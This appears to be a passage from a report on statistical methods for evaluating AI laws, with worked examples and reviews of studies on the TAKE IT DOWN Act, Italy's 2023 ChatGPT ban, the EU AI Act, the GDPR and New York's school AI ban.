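Governments are already borrowing from each other. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state laws and foreign laws on the most capable AI models and finds that they share a core set of requirements. Developers must write a safety plan, publish at least a redacted version, look for dangerous abilities in their models and reduce the risks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the number of countries with formal AI strategies kept growing, especially among poorer countries. A strategy is not a law and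 may change nothing that an analyst measures, so a strategy alone is a poor reason to exclude a country from the comparison.

The same report describes US states passing a record number of AI bills while federal policy moved towards deregulation. If a donor loosens its rules and harm there rises as a result, the estimate is biased in the opposite direction, and the treated country's law looks better than it is.

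A foreign law inspired by the original is harder to classify. A European legislator might count a Brazilian law modelled on the AI Act as one of the Act's achievements. Removing Brazil from the donor pool then gives a better estimate of the Act's effect on Europeans but leaves out an effect it had on Brazilians.

### Residents, companies or the world?

Which figure in the table is right depends on what lawmakers wanted to know. A minister responsible for the country's residents needs the effect at home, which is −20 in every row. Someone concerned with harm everywhere needs the total, which ranges from −10 to −32 even with only two countries. The estimate of −8 measures only how much more harm decreased at home than next door. A government that mistook it for the effect on residents might repeal a law that was preventing 20 cases a month.

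The AI Act's preamble refers to protecting people located in the EU, and Yew and colleagues describe a second purpose, promoting innovation there. Evaluating these purposes requires measuring the Act's effects on residents and on companies, respectively. Comparing countries is a poor way to measure the effect on companies that operate in all of them. If OpenAI or Google changed a model for every customer because of the Act, the effect on the company would be large but would not show up in any comparison between France and Japan. An analyst would have to compare what the company did before and after the Act, or compare it with companies that do not sell in Europe.

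### When companies act early

A similar error comes from anticipation, when companies change before a law takes effect. AI laws give them a lot of time to prepare. In 2025, Yew and colleagues described companies that had already started to adjust to the AI Act, when its main duties were still at least a year away.

Suppose a country has 100 cases of some harm every year for eight years and would have continued to have 100 without regulation. The government then announces a law that will start in year 11. Companies begin to prepare, and cases fall to 85 in years 9 and 10 and to 80 from year 11 onwards. The law's full effect is 20 fewer cases a year. But a straight line fitted to the first ten years slopes downwards because of the two early reductions, and extending it gives about 83 cases in year 15. An analyst who compares this with the actual 80 would conclude that the law prevented only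 three cases that year. By year 18 the line has fallen to 79, and the law looks slightly harmful.

Companies' anticipation of a law can also make it look better than it is. Because the AI Omnibus exempts most high-risk systems already on the market, companies have a reason to launch before December 2027. If that rush produces more faulty systems than usual, harm will be unusually high in the last months before the law takes effect, and part of any later fall will be a return to normal.

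Abadie advises moving the date back to before anyone could have reacted. In the example, dating the law from its announcement leaves eight flat years, and a projection of 100 gives the correct effect for every later year, which is 15 fewer cases in years 9 and 10 and 20 fewer after that. Choosing too early a date does little harm in a synthetic control study, because the method estimates a separate effect for each year and shows a gap near zero until the effect begins. It does more harm in models that assume one constant effect, because the years with no effect shrink the estimate.

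Postponing a regulation can leave an analyst with no single date when companies began to react. The University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* reports that experts call the recent changes to the AI Act a "partial retreat" before its full implementation. A company that had already rebuilt its hiring software for August 2026 would probably keep the new version, while a slower competitor could stop work for more than a year.

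### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for spillovers is to drop the countries that might be affected. *Synthetic Controls with spillover effects* (2024), which compares several methods, describes this as the usual approach. It removes much of the comparison group when there are few countries to begin with.

An evaluation of South Korea's AI Basic Act could draw its comparison countries, or donors, from the 38 members of the OECD. Twenty-two of them are in the EU and have the AI Act, which leaves 15 possible donors besides South Korea itself. A placebo test with 15 donors cannot give a p-value below 1/16, or about 0.06. Norway and Iceland follow the EU's single-market rules, and Japan passed its own AI law in 2025. Without those three there are 12 donors, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.08. The analyst would still need to check whether the same few American companies changed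 their products in all 12.

The countries that remain may also be worse matches. Neighbours are useful because the same economic shocks hit them, but Abadie notes that choosing them conflicts with the need to avoid spillovers. His study of German reunification is an example. Austria made up 42 percent of the synthetic West Germany, and reunification may have hurt Austria's economy by diverting German demand and investment. If so, the original estimate understated how much West Germany lost. But Di Stefano and Mellace found that dropping Austria made the match much worse and gave estimates about 42 percent more negative than those from their method, which keeps Austria and corrects for the spillover.

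Analysts may not know which comparison countries, or "donors," to drop. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee, 2024) uses data from before the law to predict each donor's later values, and excludes donors that depart from the prediction. It also calculates how far off the estimate could be after excluding a valid donor or keeping an invalid one. A major AI model release could push every country away from its prediction at once, and the test might then reject donors that the law never affected.

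Di Stefano and Mellace's method avoids dropping anyone. The analyst builds a synthetic version of the exposed donor as well as the treated country, and each can be part of the other. With one exposed donor, this gives two equations:

Gap at home = effect at home − w × effect on the donor

Gap in the donor = effect on the donor − v × effect at home

Here w is the donor's weight in the synthetic treated country, and v is the treated country's weight in the synthetic donor. Suppose w is 0.5, v is 0.4, and the measured gaps are −14 in the treated country and −4 in the donor. The only effects that fit both equations are −20 in the treated country and −12 in the donor, so the analyst recovers the true figures from the table. Without the correction, the estimated effect in the treated country would have been −14.

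The method fails when there is no third country to compare with. If the two countries are each other's only donor, w and v are both 1, and the gaps are −8 and +8. The two equations then contain the same information. Effects of −20 and −12 fit, but so do −8 and 0, or 0 and +8. Cao and Dowd similarly conclude that if a law affects all the countries in a larger comparison group equally, no calculation on these data can separate the effect at home from the spillover. When the sizes of the spillovers are unknown, the method needs at least one unaffected donor.

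Cao and Dowd can sometimes do without an unaffected donor by assuming a pattern of spillovers, for example that they shrink with distance. This assumption is reasonable for cigarettes, which people have to carry, but strange for a chatbot update, which reaches New Zealand as easily as Norway. They also offer a test of whether the chosen pattern fits the data, but they warn that passing it does not prove the pattern right. They advise treating any country whose exposure is in doubt as exposed, which for AI could leave no unexposed country.

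Cao and Dowd's method does well when it has enough data. In a simulation with one treated place, 13 exposed places and 37 unexposed ones, the true effect was 5. When the unexposed places closely resembled the treated one, dropping the exposed places worked slightly better, with a typical error of 1.10 compared with 1.18 for Cao and Dowd's method. When the unexposed places were very different from the treated one, dropping the exposed places gave an error of 3.81, while Cao and Dowd's method gave 1.48 because it extrapolated beyond the range of the unexposed places.

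But the simulation also had 50 periods of data from before the law. Cao and Dowd judge whether an effect is unusual by comparing it with the errors in those earlier periods. This method doesn't need many donors, but it does need a long record. If an AI harm has only four yearly figures from before the law, chance alone would produce a gap larger than all four earlier errors about one time in five.

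Dating a law from its announcement leaves fewer years of data from before the law and fewer donor countries. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so an analyst who dates the law from the proposal has no earlier record of harm from chatbots like it. If companies react to proposals, a country with a serious proposal also no longer counts as a country without a law. Canada's government introduced an AI bill in 2022 that never passed, and an analyst who dates the EU's law from 2021 because companies read drafts would have to consider removing Canada from the donors.

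## What have studies of actual AI rules found?

Several research teams have estimated the effects of AI rules despite these obstacles. The most detailed evidence is on an American law against deepfake pornography and Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT, both of which changed the situation within days. Evidence on the EU AI Act is more limited and mostly shows how investors and companies reacted.

### Deepfakes after the TAKE IT DOWN Act

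The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images on request. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, after President Trump had indicated that he would sign it. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for this material, shut down on 5 May, two weeks before the Act became law on 19 May. Its operators blamed the loss of a "critical service provider".

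Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened on three other sites. One was 4chan, an anonymous message board, and they call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 and, where possible, contributors who had not posted in the previous two months. For each section that hosted deepfakes, they built a synthetic control from other pornographic sections of the same site. This controls for anything that affects the whole site equally, such as seasonal changes in traffic.

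| Section | What they counted | Weekly gap from the synthetic section | p-value | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, request board | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
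| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |

Five of the seven measures rose by more than in any placebo test. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count the 4chan result as significant because it has the lowest p-value possible with ten boards, but that value, 0.10, does not meet the usual 5 percent standard. They conclude that the law and the closure moved deepfake activity around without reducing it.

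The study cannot separate the Act's effect from the closure's, because the two came a week apart. If the Act caused the closure, then any resulting move of users to other sites is part of the Act's effect. If the provider closed for other reasons, the closure was a separate event. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore treat the two as one combined intervention.

The figures suggest that posting didn't fall overall, although the closure means that a rise on the three remaining sites doesn't rule this out. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Even if all those posts had moved to Website A, they would explain less than a fifth of the extra 737 posts a week there. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average when it closed, and people who had only watched may have started to post elsewhere, but movement between sites is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

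Something else may have been raising the numbers, since posts on Website A began to diverge from the synthetic section in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start date back to 16 March, the average gap barely changed, but the error ratio (the typical gap after the start date divided by the typical gap before it) rose from about 9 to about 25, so March fits the data better than April as the start of the change.

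Users may have been reacting early to the American bill. But 16 March was also the deadline set by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content under the Online Safety Act. If users expected either law to make other sites stricter, they could have moved to Website A, which appears to ignore removal requests. The data cannot show which law mattered, or whether either did.

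An incident took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, and it returned three days before the House vote. All its boards went down together, so the synthetic control should remove most of the outage's effect, but only if users returned to every board at the same pace.

Better image generators are another possible cause. If a new tool made deepfakes easier to produce that spring, posts would have risen in the AI sections and hardly at all in the others. Synthetic control can't correct for this, because it builds its comparison from sections without AI images, which a new AI tool would barely affect. The results from Website B fit this explanation. Its "AI-generated" section grew, but that label also covers pictures of people who don't exist, which the Act does not address. The "Fakes" label, for pictures altered to look like someone else, showed no clear change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro warn that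 users may also have changed the labels they chose.

The law may also have affected the comparison sections. The Act covers real intimate images as well as synthetic ones, and some of the comparison sections may contain images posted without consent. If the Act discouraged those posts, the synthetic control would be too low, and the deepfake sections would seem to have grown more than they did.

The study is good evidence that the Act's passage did not quickly scare users away from these sites. It is weaker evidence about the Act as a whole, because the data stop in September 2025 and platforms had until May 2026 to set up their removal process. The sites are also unusual, and a law that works mainly by making ordinary social networks remove images faster would have little effect on a forum whose servers seem to be in Belize.

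Similar movement between sites followed two American bills against online sex trafficking, which Congress passed in 2018. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a study that found two large advertising sites closed within weeks, and within months advertisements had increased on sites outside American jurisdiction.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italian internet addresses after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' personal data. It restored access on 28 April after adding age checks and a way for users to object to the use of their data in training. Researchers could treat the four weeks as an experiment, with the rest of Europe as the control group.

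In Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the two economists reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Their method was a form of difference-in-differences:

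Activity(i, t) = u(i) + d(t) + b·Ban(i, t) + error

Here u(i) is user i's usual level of activity, and d(t) is whatever affects all users on day t. Ban(i, t) is 1 for Italians during the ban and 0 otherwise, so b is the estimated effect of the ban.

The evidence for the headline figure is weak. The chance that a user published a finished version of some software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent, or by about half. The 95 percent interval for that fall runs from about 9 percent to about 91 percent. The figure also applies only to users who listed an employer or other organisation. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of activity for these users and four for users without an affiliation, and only this measure, for this group, showed a significant change in those two days. If the eight tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least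 one such result about a third of the time.

The same economists later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), and no longer found the 50 percent fall. They followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the control group, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They found no significant change in overall output, although Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", GitHub's term for a reported bug or task.

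The less experienced half of users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10 percent more likely to be active in the two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, since beginners are the least able to spot them, though they also mention that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. They found no comparable pattern when they repeated the analysis as if the ban had begun a weekend earlier, or when they ran it on the week before Easter 2022.

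Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They compared Italy with France and Portugal, using data on 88,022 GitHub users from the eight weeks before the ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT lowered a combined measure of coding activity by 6.4 percent, and activity fell most among less experienced programmers. Programmers also took up fewer new programming languages.

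| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period after the ban began | Two working days, then three more | Four working days | Four weeks, plus four after it ended |
| Main result | Software releases down about 50% for two days | No overall change in output | Coding activity down 6.4% |
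| Less experienced users | Few-follower accounts less likely to release software | More active | Lost the most |

The two later results could both be right. A beginner might work better for a few days without faulty suggestions and then fall behind for lack of help. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short because software takes weeks to plan, write and test. But a longer window also includes more unrelated events, such as national holidays that fall on different days in different countries. Because only one country was treated, researchers can't check which result would recur in a second ban.

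Many Italians also got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a synthetic version built from other EU countries. They found that on the first working day of the block, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose by about 52 points on Google's 0-to-100 index. Over the week, use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, kept working throughout.

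Because of these workarounds, many Italians never lost access to ChatGPT, so the estimates are too small as a measure of how useful it was to programmers. An evaluation of the regulator's order should not adjust for the workarounds, though, since they are part of what the order caused.

### What the stock market made of the ban

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, compared the share prices of 228 listed Italian companies with those of 228 companies in the rest of the EU and the UK that were similar in industry, size and profitability. During the ban, shares of Italian companies in information and professional services, where ChatGPT could do more of the work, did about 9 percent worse than those of similar companies elsewhere.

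This figure seems too large to come from losing a chatbot for a month. If a company's shares are worth twenty years of its profits, losing four weeks of profit would lower its value by about 0.4 percent. So either investors expected something more lasting, such as tougher AI regulation in Italy, or the figure includes the effects of other events. Bertomeu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because prices did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. But we would also expect no recovery if the ban had little to do with the fall.

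More than half of the 8.7 percent estimate comes from the comparison group. Exposed companies in the matched European sample did 4.7 percent better than other companies over the same weeks, and the estimate assumes that exposed Italian companies would otherwise have had the same advantage. Exposed Italian companies did about 4 percent worse than other Italian companies. The calculation also gives large companies more weight, so bad news about one or two of them could account for part of that gap.

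Other European countries may also have been poor controls because France, Spain and Germany announced their own investigations of ChatGPT in April, and investors may have feared bans there too. If so, share prices in the control group would also have fallen, and the comparison would understate the effect. Bertomeu and colleagues repeated the analysis with only British companies as controls and got similar results. They found no effect on the Italian stock market as a whole.

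Their comparison of financial analysts is more convincing. It covers analysts in Italy and abroad who publish forecasts for Italian companies. News about a company reaches both groups, so it cannot explain a difference between them. During the ban, the analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on this result and also finds that the effect was stronger among analysts whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use. An Italian public holiday could reduce the number of forecasts, but it would not affect those analysts more than others.

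### Why a ban is easier to study than a law

Italy's ban on ChatGPT avoided several of the problems that make national AI laws hard to evaluate. No newspaper had predicted it, so companies and users had no time to change their behaviour in advance. It started on one date for everyone, whereas the AI Act phases in its duties over several years. French and Spanish users kept the same ChatGPT, so the control countries were largely unaffected. The ban lasted only four weeks, a period in which little else changes. Its end also offered a second test, because its effects should have started to reverse when access returned.

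These studies show only how people cope when a tool suddenly becomes unavailable. Most AI laws leave the tool available and change how companies build, test or label it, and companies have years to adapt. Studying a four-week ban can't show whether a labelling rule would make people trust synthetic audio less, or whether an auditing rule would lead companies to fix biased software.

### Early evidence on the EU AI Act

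Share prices can also be used to study a slow law, if investors learn something important about it on a known day. This is called an event study. The analyst estimates how a share would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and compares that with what it did:

Abnormal return = actual return − expected return

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, applies this to the Commission's April 2021 proposal. Companies with both a deeper presence in the EU and faster hiring of AI staff had higher returns when the proposal came out. The gains were larger for companies with high-risk AI or previous compliance experience, and company size and lobbying did not explain the pattern. The paper's interpretation is that knowing how to operate under EU rules became more valuable.

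The result compares companies with one another, so it would look the same if every company lost value and those used to EU rules lost less. It does not show that investors thought the Act was good for business in general. The paper also finds that companies expanding in AI with a strong EU presence made a larger share of their sales there when their competitors were less established, so part of their gain may have come at those competitors' expense.

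The date raises further problems. The Commission had published a white paper on AI regulation in February 2020, so investors already expected some kind of law, and share prices in April 2021 could reflect only what was new in the proposal. The proposal also came before ChatGPT and lacked the rules for general-purpose models, so investors were valuing a different law from the one that legislators passed in 2024.

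The obvious way to study the AI Act's effect on investment and start-ups is to compare the EU with the United States before and after the Act was proposed. The comparison has to account for the AI boom that followed the release of ChatGPT, an American product, because the boom may have helped American start-ups more than European ones. The Act also affects the control group, since American companies that sell AI in the EU have to follow it.

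Investment totals are also erratic. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) puts very large deals at about 73 percent of the value of global AI investment. Suppose a country's AI companies raise €3.7 billion in a year, €2.7 billion of it from a few such deals. If a single €1 billion deal closes the following January instead of in December, the year's total falls by 27 percent, even though no law caused the delay. Counting deals instead of euros reduces this problem.

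The same paper shows how much the choice of start date could affect a study of hiring. Across 27 countries, the median of a published AI hiring index was between 1.5 and 3.4 from 2018 to 2020, negative from 2021 to 2023, then 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025. An analyst using a series like this would see a slump if they dated the AI Act from its proposal in 2021, but a boom if they dated it from its passage in 2024. The post-pandemic swings in technology hiring and the arrival of ChatGPT are more plausible causes of both than the Act.

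Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation, while 60 percent said they had not. The survey took place in 2025, before the AI Act's main duties applied, and the developers mostly mentioned data handling and safety checks, so some may have been describing data protection law. A survey also can't show how many of those features the companies would have dropped anyway because of cost or lack of demand.

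South Korea's AI Basic Act has an even shorter record. During its grace period, a study could at most measure how companies respond to duties that the government is barely enforcing.

### Venture capital after the GDPR

Of the laws with several years of data, the GDPR is the closest precedent for the AI Act. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. Like the AI Act, it applies across the EU and covers foreign companies that serve Europeans.

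*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* uses deals from 2014 to 2019 and a triple-difference design. This adds a further comparison to difference-in-differences, between industries that depend heavily on personal data and industries that do not:

Effect = (change in data-heavy European industries − change in other European industries) − (change in data-heavy US industries − change in other US industries)

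A recession in Europe that hits all industries equally cancels out within the first bracket, and a worldwide loss of enthusiasm for data-heavy companies cancels out between the two brackets. Something other than the GDPR that affected only data-heavy companies in Europe could still bias the estimate.

The estimate is a relative fall of 19.2 percent in deals in data-heavy European industries that involved American investors and no European ones. It doesn't measure the fall in funding, because a deal would also leave this category if an American investor responded to the new rules by bringing in a European partner, even though the start-up still got its money. The study's other results are consistent with such a shift. Americans became less likely to lead a deal or to invest alone, and lead investors tended to be closer to the companies they backed.

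The regulation may have affected both comparison groups. Other European industries also hold personal data about customers and staff, so they bore some of the cost, which would make the estimate too small. American data companies could have gained investment that would otherwise have gone to Europe, which would make the estimate too large. The invented figures below show the second problem.

| Deals a year | Before | After | Change |
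|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, data-heavy | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Europe, other | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| United States, data-heavy | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| United States, other | 100 | 105 | +5 |

The European industries differ by 15 deals and the American ones by 5 in the other direction, so the estimate is −20. But if the 5 extra American deals were European deals that had moved, Europe lost 15 deals because of the law, and the estimate counts 5 of them twice.

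*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary of the study, graphs monthly deals. American investors went from about 200 deals a month in American start-ups in 2014 to about 350 after the GDPR took effect, while their European deals fell from about 80 to 50. European investors, however, made fewer deals on both sides of the Atlantic, whereas their American deals should have risen if the GDPR had simply shifted investment to America. Something may have made them less active overall, but the graph alone can't show whether it was the GDPR.

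### The harm that did not happen

These studies work best for responses recorded daily or weekly. Stock exchanges record every price, GitHub stores every change to public code, and forums date every post. None of the studies estimates how much harm a rule prevented.

| Rule | Main purpose | What researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Protecting people from the publication of intimate images | Posts and contributors on three sites |
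| Italy's order on ChatGPT | Protecting personal data | Coding activity, workarounds, share prices, analysts' forecasts |
| EU AI Act proposal | Protecting people's safety and rights | Share prices |
| GDPR | Protecting personal data | Venture capital deals |

The deepfake study comes closest, but a count of posts is still a poor measure of harm to victims. It gives a hundred pictures of one film star a hundred times the weight of a single picture of a schoolgirl that her classmates pass around. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a sample of 1,000 requests on 4chan, 86 percent asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private people such as wives, colleagues and classmates. A fall in the number of victims would matter far more than a fall in posts, but the forums don't record how many victims there are.

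Studies of the other rules mostly measure costs to business, so adding up the published estimates would give a total cost but no estimate of the benefits. Benefits are hard to estimate even for a narrow rule, as New York City's hiring law showed.

In the Italian case, the usual comparison could not have detected the main benefit. Italy's regulator wanted better protection for personal data, and OpenAI responded by giving users across Europe more information and a right to object. Because people in France, Spain and Portugal received these changes too, comparing Italy with those countries after April 2023 would show no benefit from them.

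## What can analysts do when no comparison is credible?

Evaluators of AI laws will often lack a credible control group. France, Spain and Portugal, for example, were poor controls for the privacy of ChatGPT users in Italy. Evaluators can still learn something by accepting a range instead of a single figure, or by answering a narrower question than whether the law worked.

### How wrong can the comparison be?

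Few analysts believe that the parallel-trends assumption behind difference-in-differences holds exactly for two countries. In *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates*, Manski and Pepper (2018) used a weaker assumption to study American laws that make it easier to carry a concealed gun. They allowed crime trends in Virginia, Maryland and Illinois to differ up to a stated limit, based on how far the states had diverged before the law. Their method gives a range of possible effects. Under the limits they thought reasonable, the laws raised some crimes and lowered others.

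Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed this into a general method. They also ask how far the trends could diverge before the study's conclusion fails. The starting point is simple:

Effect = measured change in the gap − change in the gap that would have happened anyway

The gap is the treated country's outcome minus the comparison country's. Nobody can observe how the gap would have changed without the law, so the analyst assumes that this change in any one year would have been at most M times the largest yearly change before the law.

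In an invented example, the gap in cloned-voice fraud between two countries changed by +2, −3 and +1 cases per 100,000 people in the three years before one of them passed a labelling law. The gap then fell by 8 in the law's first year and by 11 in total over three years.

| Limit on divergence | Effect in the first year | Effect by the third year |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed (M = 0) | −8 | −11 |
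| As large as the worst year before the law (M = 1) | −11 to −5 | −20 to −2 |
| Twice as large (M = 2) | −14 to −2 | −29 to +7 |

The range widens over time because the countries can diverge by up to 3M each year, or up to 9M after three years. The conclusion that the law reduced fraud holds for M up to about 2.7 in the first year, but only up to about 1.2 in the third. *HonestDiD*, the guide to Rambachan and Roth's software, calls these limits breakdown values.

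The guide applies the method to the American states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in 2014. If the divergence after the expansion could be as large as the worst one before it (M = 1), the 95 percent confidence interval for the first-year effect on insurance coverage runs from 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points. If it could be twice as large (M = 2), the interval runs from −0.1 to 8.8. The estimated rise in coverage therefore remains statistically significant until the allowed divergence is almost twice the worst one before the expansion.

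For trends that drift apart gradually, Rambachan and Roth also offer a limit on how much the slope of the difference can change from one year to the next. If the slope can't change at all, the method extends the old difference in a straight line. The Medicaid finding holds with a yearly change in slope of 2 percentage points but not 3. A similar calculation would have helped in the Australian dispute, where researchers argued over which projection was right and seldom reported how wrong theirs could be before their conclusion changed.

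The reliability of these ranges depends on how well the years before the law predict the years after it. Even if yearly divergences keep behaving as they did, the next one has a one in four chance of exceeding the largest of three earlier ones. A new AI model that one country adopts faster than the other could cause a much larger divergence. The software also requires an estimate of sampling error, which usually comes from data on many treated and untreated places. With one country, the analyst can compute the ranges in the table but will struggle to widen them to account for noisy data.

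Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, extends the method to cases where people act before the law starts:

Effect = measured change in the gap + early effect − change in the gap that would have happened anyway

If companies' preparations had already prevented 2 cases in the last year before the labelling law, the early effect is −2, and the first-year effect, assuming no divergence, is −10 instead of −8. The preparations also change the pre-law record that the limit depends on, because without them the gap would have widened by 3 that year instead of 1.

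The data from before the law cannot separate preparation for it from ordinary divergence, but an analyst can try many combinations of the two and report which ones overturn the conclusion. When a law has a clear gap between announcement and start, Fenaroli uses it to judge how large the early effects probably were. Medicare's prescription drug benefit, for example, had a two-year gap, during which some older Americans put off buying medicines until their coverage began. This approach fits the EU AI Act less well because legislators moved its main start dates while companies were preparing.

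### Comparing companies on either side of a line

When a law treats similar companies or products differently, an analyst can compare them within one country. Leigh and Neill similarly compared Australian states that surrendered different numbers of guns.

Under the EU AI Act, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, unless the company shows otherwise. Its developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations is probably much like one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵, but only the first has these duties. Statisticians call a comparison of this kind a regression discontinuity:

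Effect at the line = average outcome just above it − average outcome just below it

The outcome might be the number of weeks a company spent on safety tests before release. Harm would be a poor choice because police records seldom show which model a fraudster used.

Too few models fall near the compute threshold for a good study. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) collects outside estimates of 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 6.3 × 10²⁴ for Llama 3 70B, more than a factor of three apart. Most companies that sell well-known models don't publish these figures, and an estimate that is off by a factor of two could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The Commission is better placed than outsiders to do this study because companies must notify it when a model crosses the threshold.

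Companies can also choose which side of the line their models fall on. A developer could avoid the duties by stopping training at 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a practice evaluators call bunching. If the developers who stop short are also the ones who test least, the models just below the line will look badly tested for reasons unrelated to the law, and the comparison will overstate the law's effect. An analyst should therefore count the models on each side first. Many models just below the line and hardly any just above it would be a reason to distrust the comparison, but also good evidence that the law had changed what companies build.

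Even a sound result would apply only to models trained with close to 10²⁵ operations. It would not show what the duties achieve for the largest models, which legislators worry about most.

Staged start dates offer another comparison. The EU's high-risk duties will start eight months earlier for AI in areas such as hiring than for AI built into products with their own safety rules. During those months, an analyst could compare testing and documentation in the two groups. But recruitment software and medical devices are very different businesses, and because systems already on the market are exempt, few products in either group will have changed in that time.

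A closer match might be two products from one company, such as a hiring tool that the Act covers and a marketing tool that it doesn't. The same managers and engineers make both, so a difference that appears after December 2027 is hard to attribute to the company. But if the company applies its new tests to everything it sells, the comparison will show no effect.

### New York's school ban

In September 2026 New York City banned student use of generative AI from preschool through eighth grade for one school year. The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that high schools may still allow limited use, so the rules now differ between eighth and ninth grade.

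The city assigns grades by calendar year of birth, so most students born on 31 December 2012 are in ninth grade and most born a day later are in eighth. Because the two groups are nearly the same age but differ in schooling, an analyst would have to compare the gap between them with the same gap in years before the ban.

Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that the new policy, besides banning AI, limits middle school students to 45 minutes a day on individual devices. If eighth graders' writing improves, the analyst can't tell whether the AI ban or the screen limit was responsible. Comparing them with ninth graders is also hard because the two grades take different state exams and usually attend different schools.

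The difference in actual AI use between the grades may also be small. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) lists exceptions for coding, robotics and assistive technology for students with disabilities or those learning English. Students of any age can use a chatbot at home, and high school students have only limited access at school. Finding no difference in outcomes between the grades would therefore be weak evidence of how heavy AI use affects children.

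Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students in the same week, according to *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), so analysts cannot compare students on either side of a cutoff there. But high school students in Los Angeles are banned from tools that some high school students in New York can use, while younger students in both cities face a ban. An analyst could check whether the difference between older and younger students changes in one city and not the other. This would require a test that both cities use, since California and New York have their own exams.

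### Products that reach countries at different times

Companies often release a product in some countries before others, which creates a temporary control group. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) studies one such release at Change.org, a petition website that added a tool for drafting petitions from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access from 2 October 2023, eleven weeks before users in Australia.

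Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions and compared the eleven weeks after the site tested the tool with 65 weeks before testing began. They left out the 26 weeks of testing because they couldn't tell who had access. They estimate that more than half of the petitions written with access to the tool were AI-generated.

| Outcome | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
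| Median length | 110 words | +54 words |
| Reading level | School grade 8 | +1.5 grades |
| Similarity between petitions (scale from −1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.056 |
| Share that got a comment within 30 days | not given | −2.5 percentage points (95 percent interval, −6.4 to +1.3) |

Independent raters also rated the petitions written with access as better written and more persuasive, but readers did not respond to them more often. The non-significant result is more informative here than it was for Australian gun homicides, because the interval rules out an improvement of more than 1.3 points, though it is still compatible with a considerable decline.

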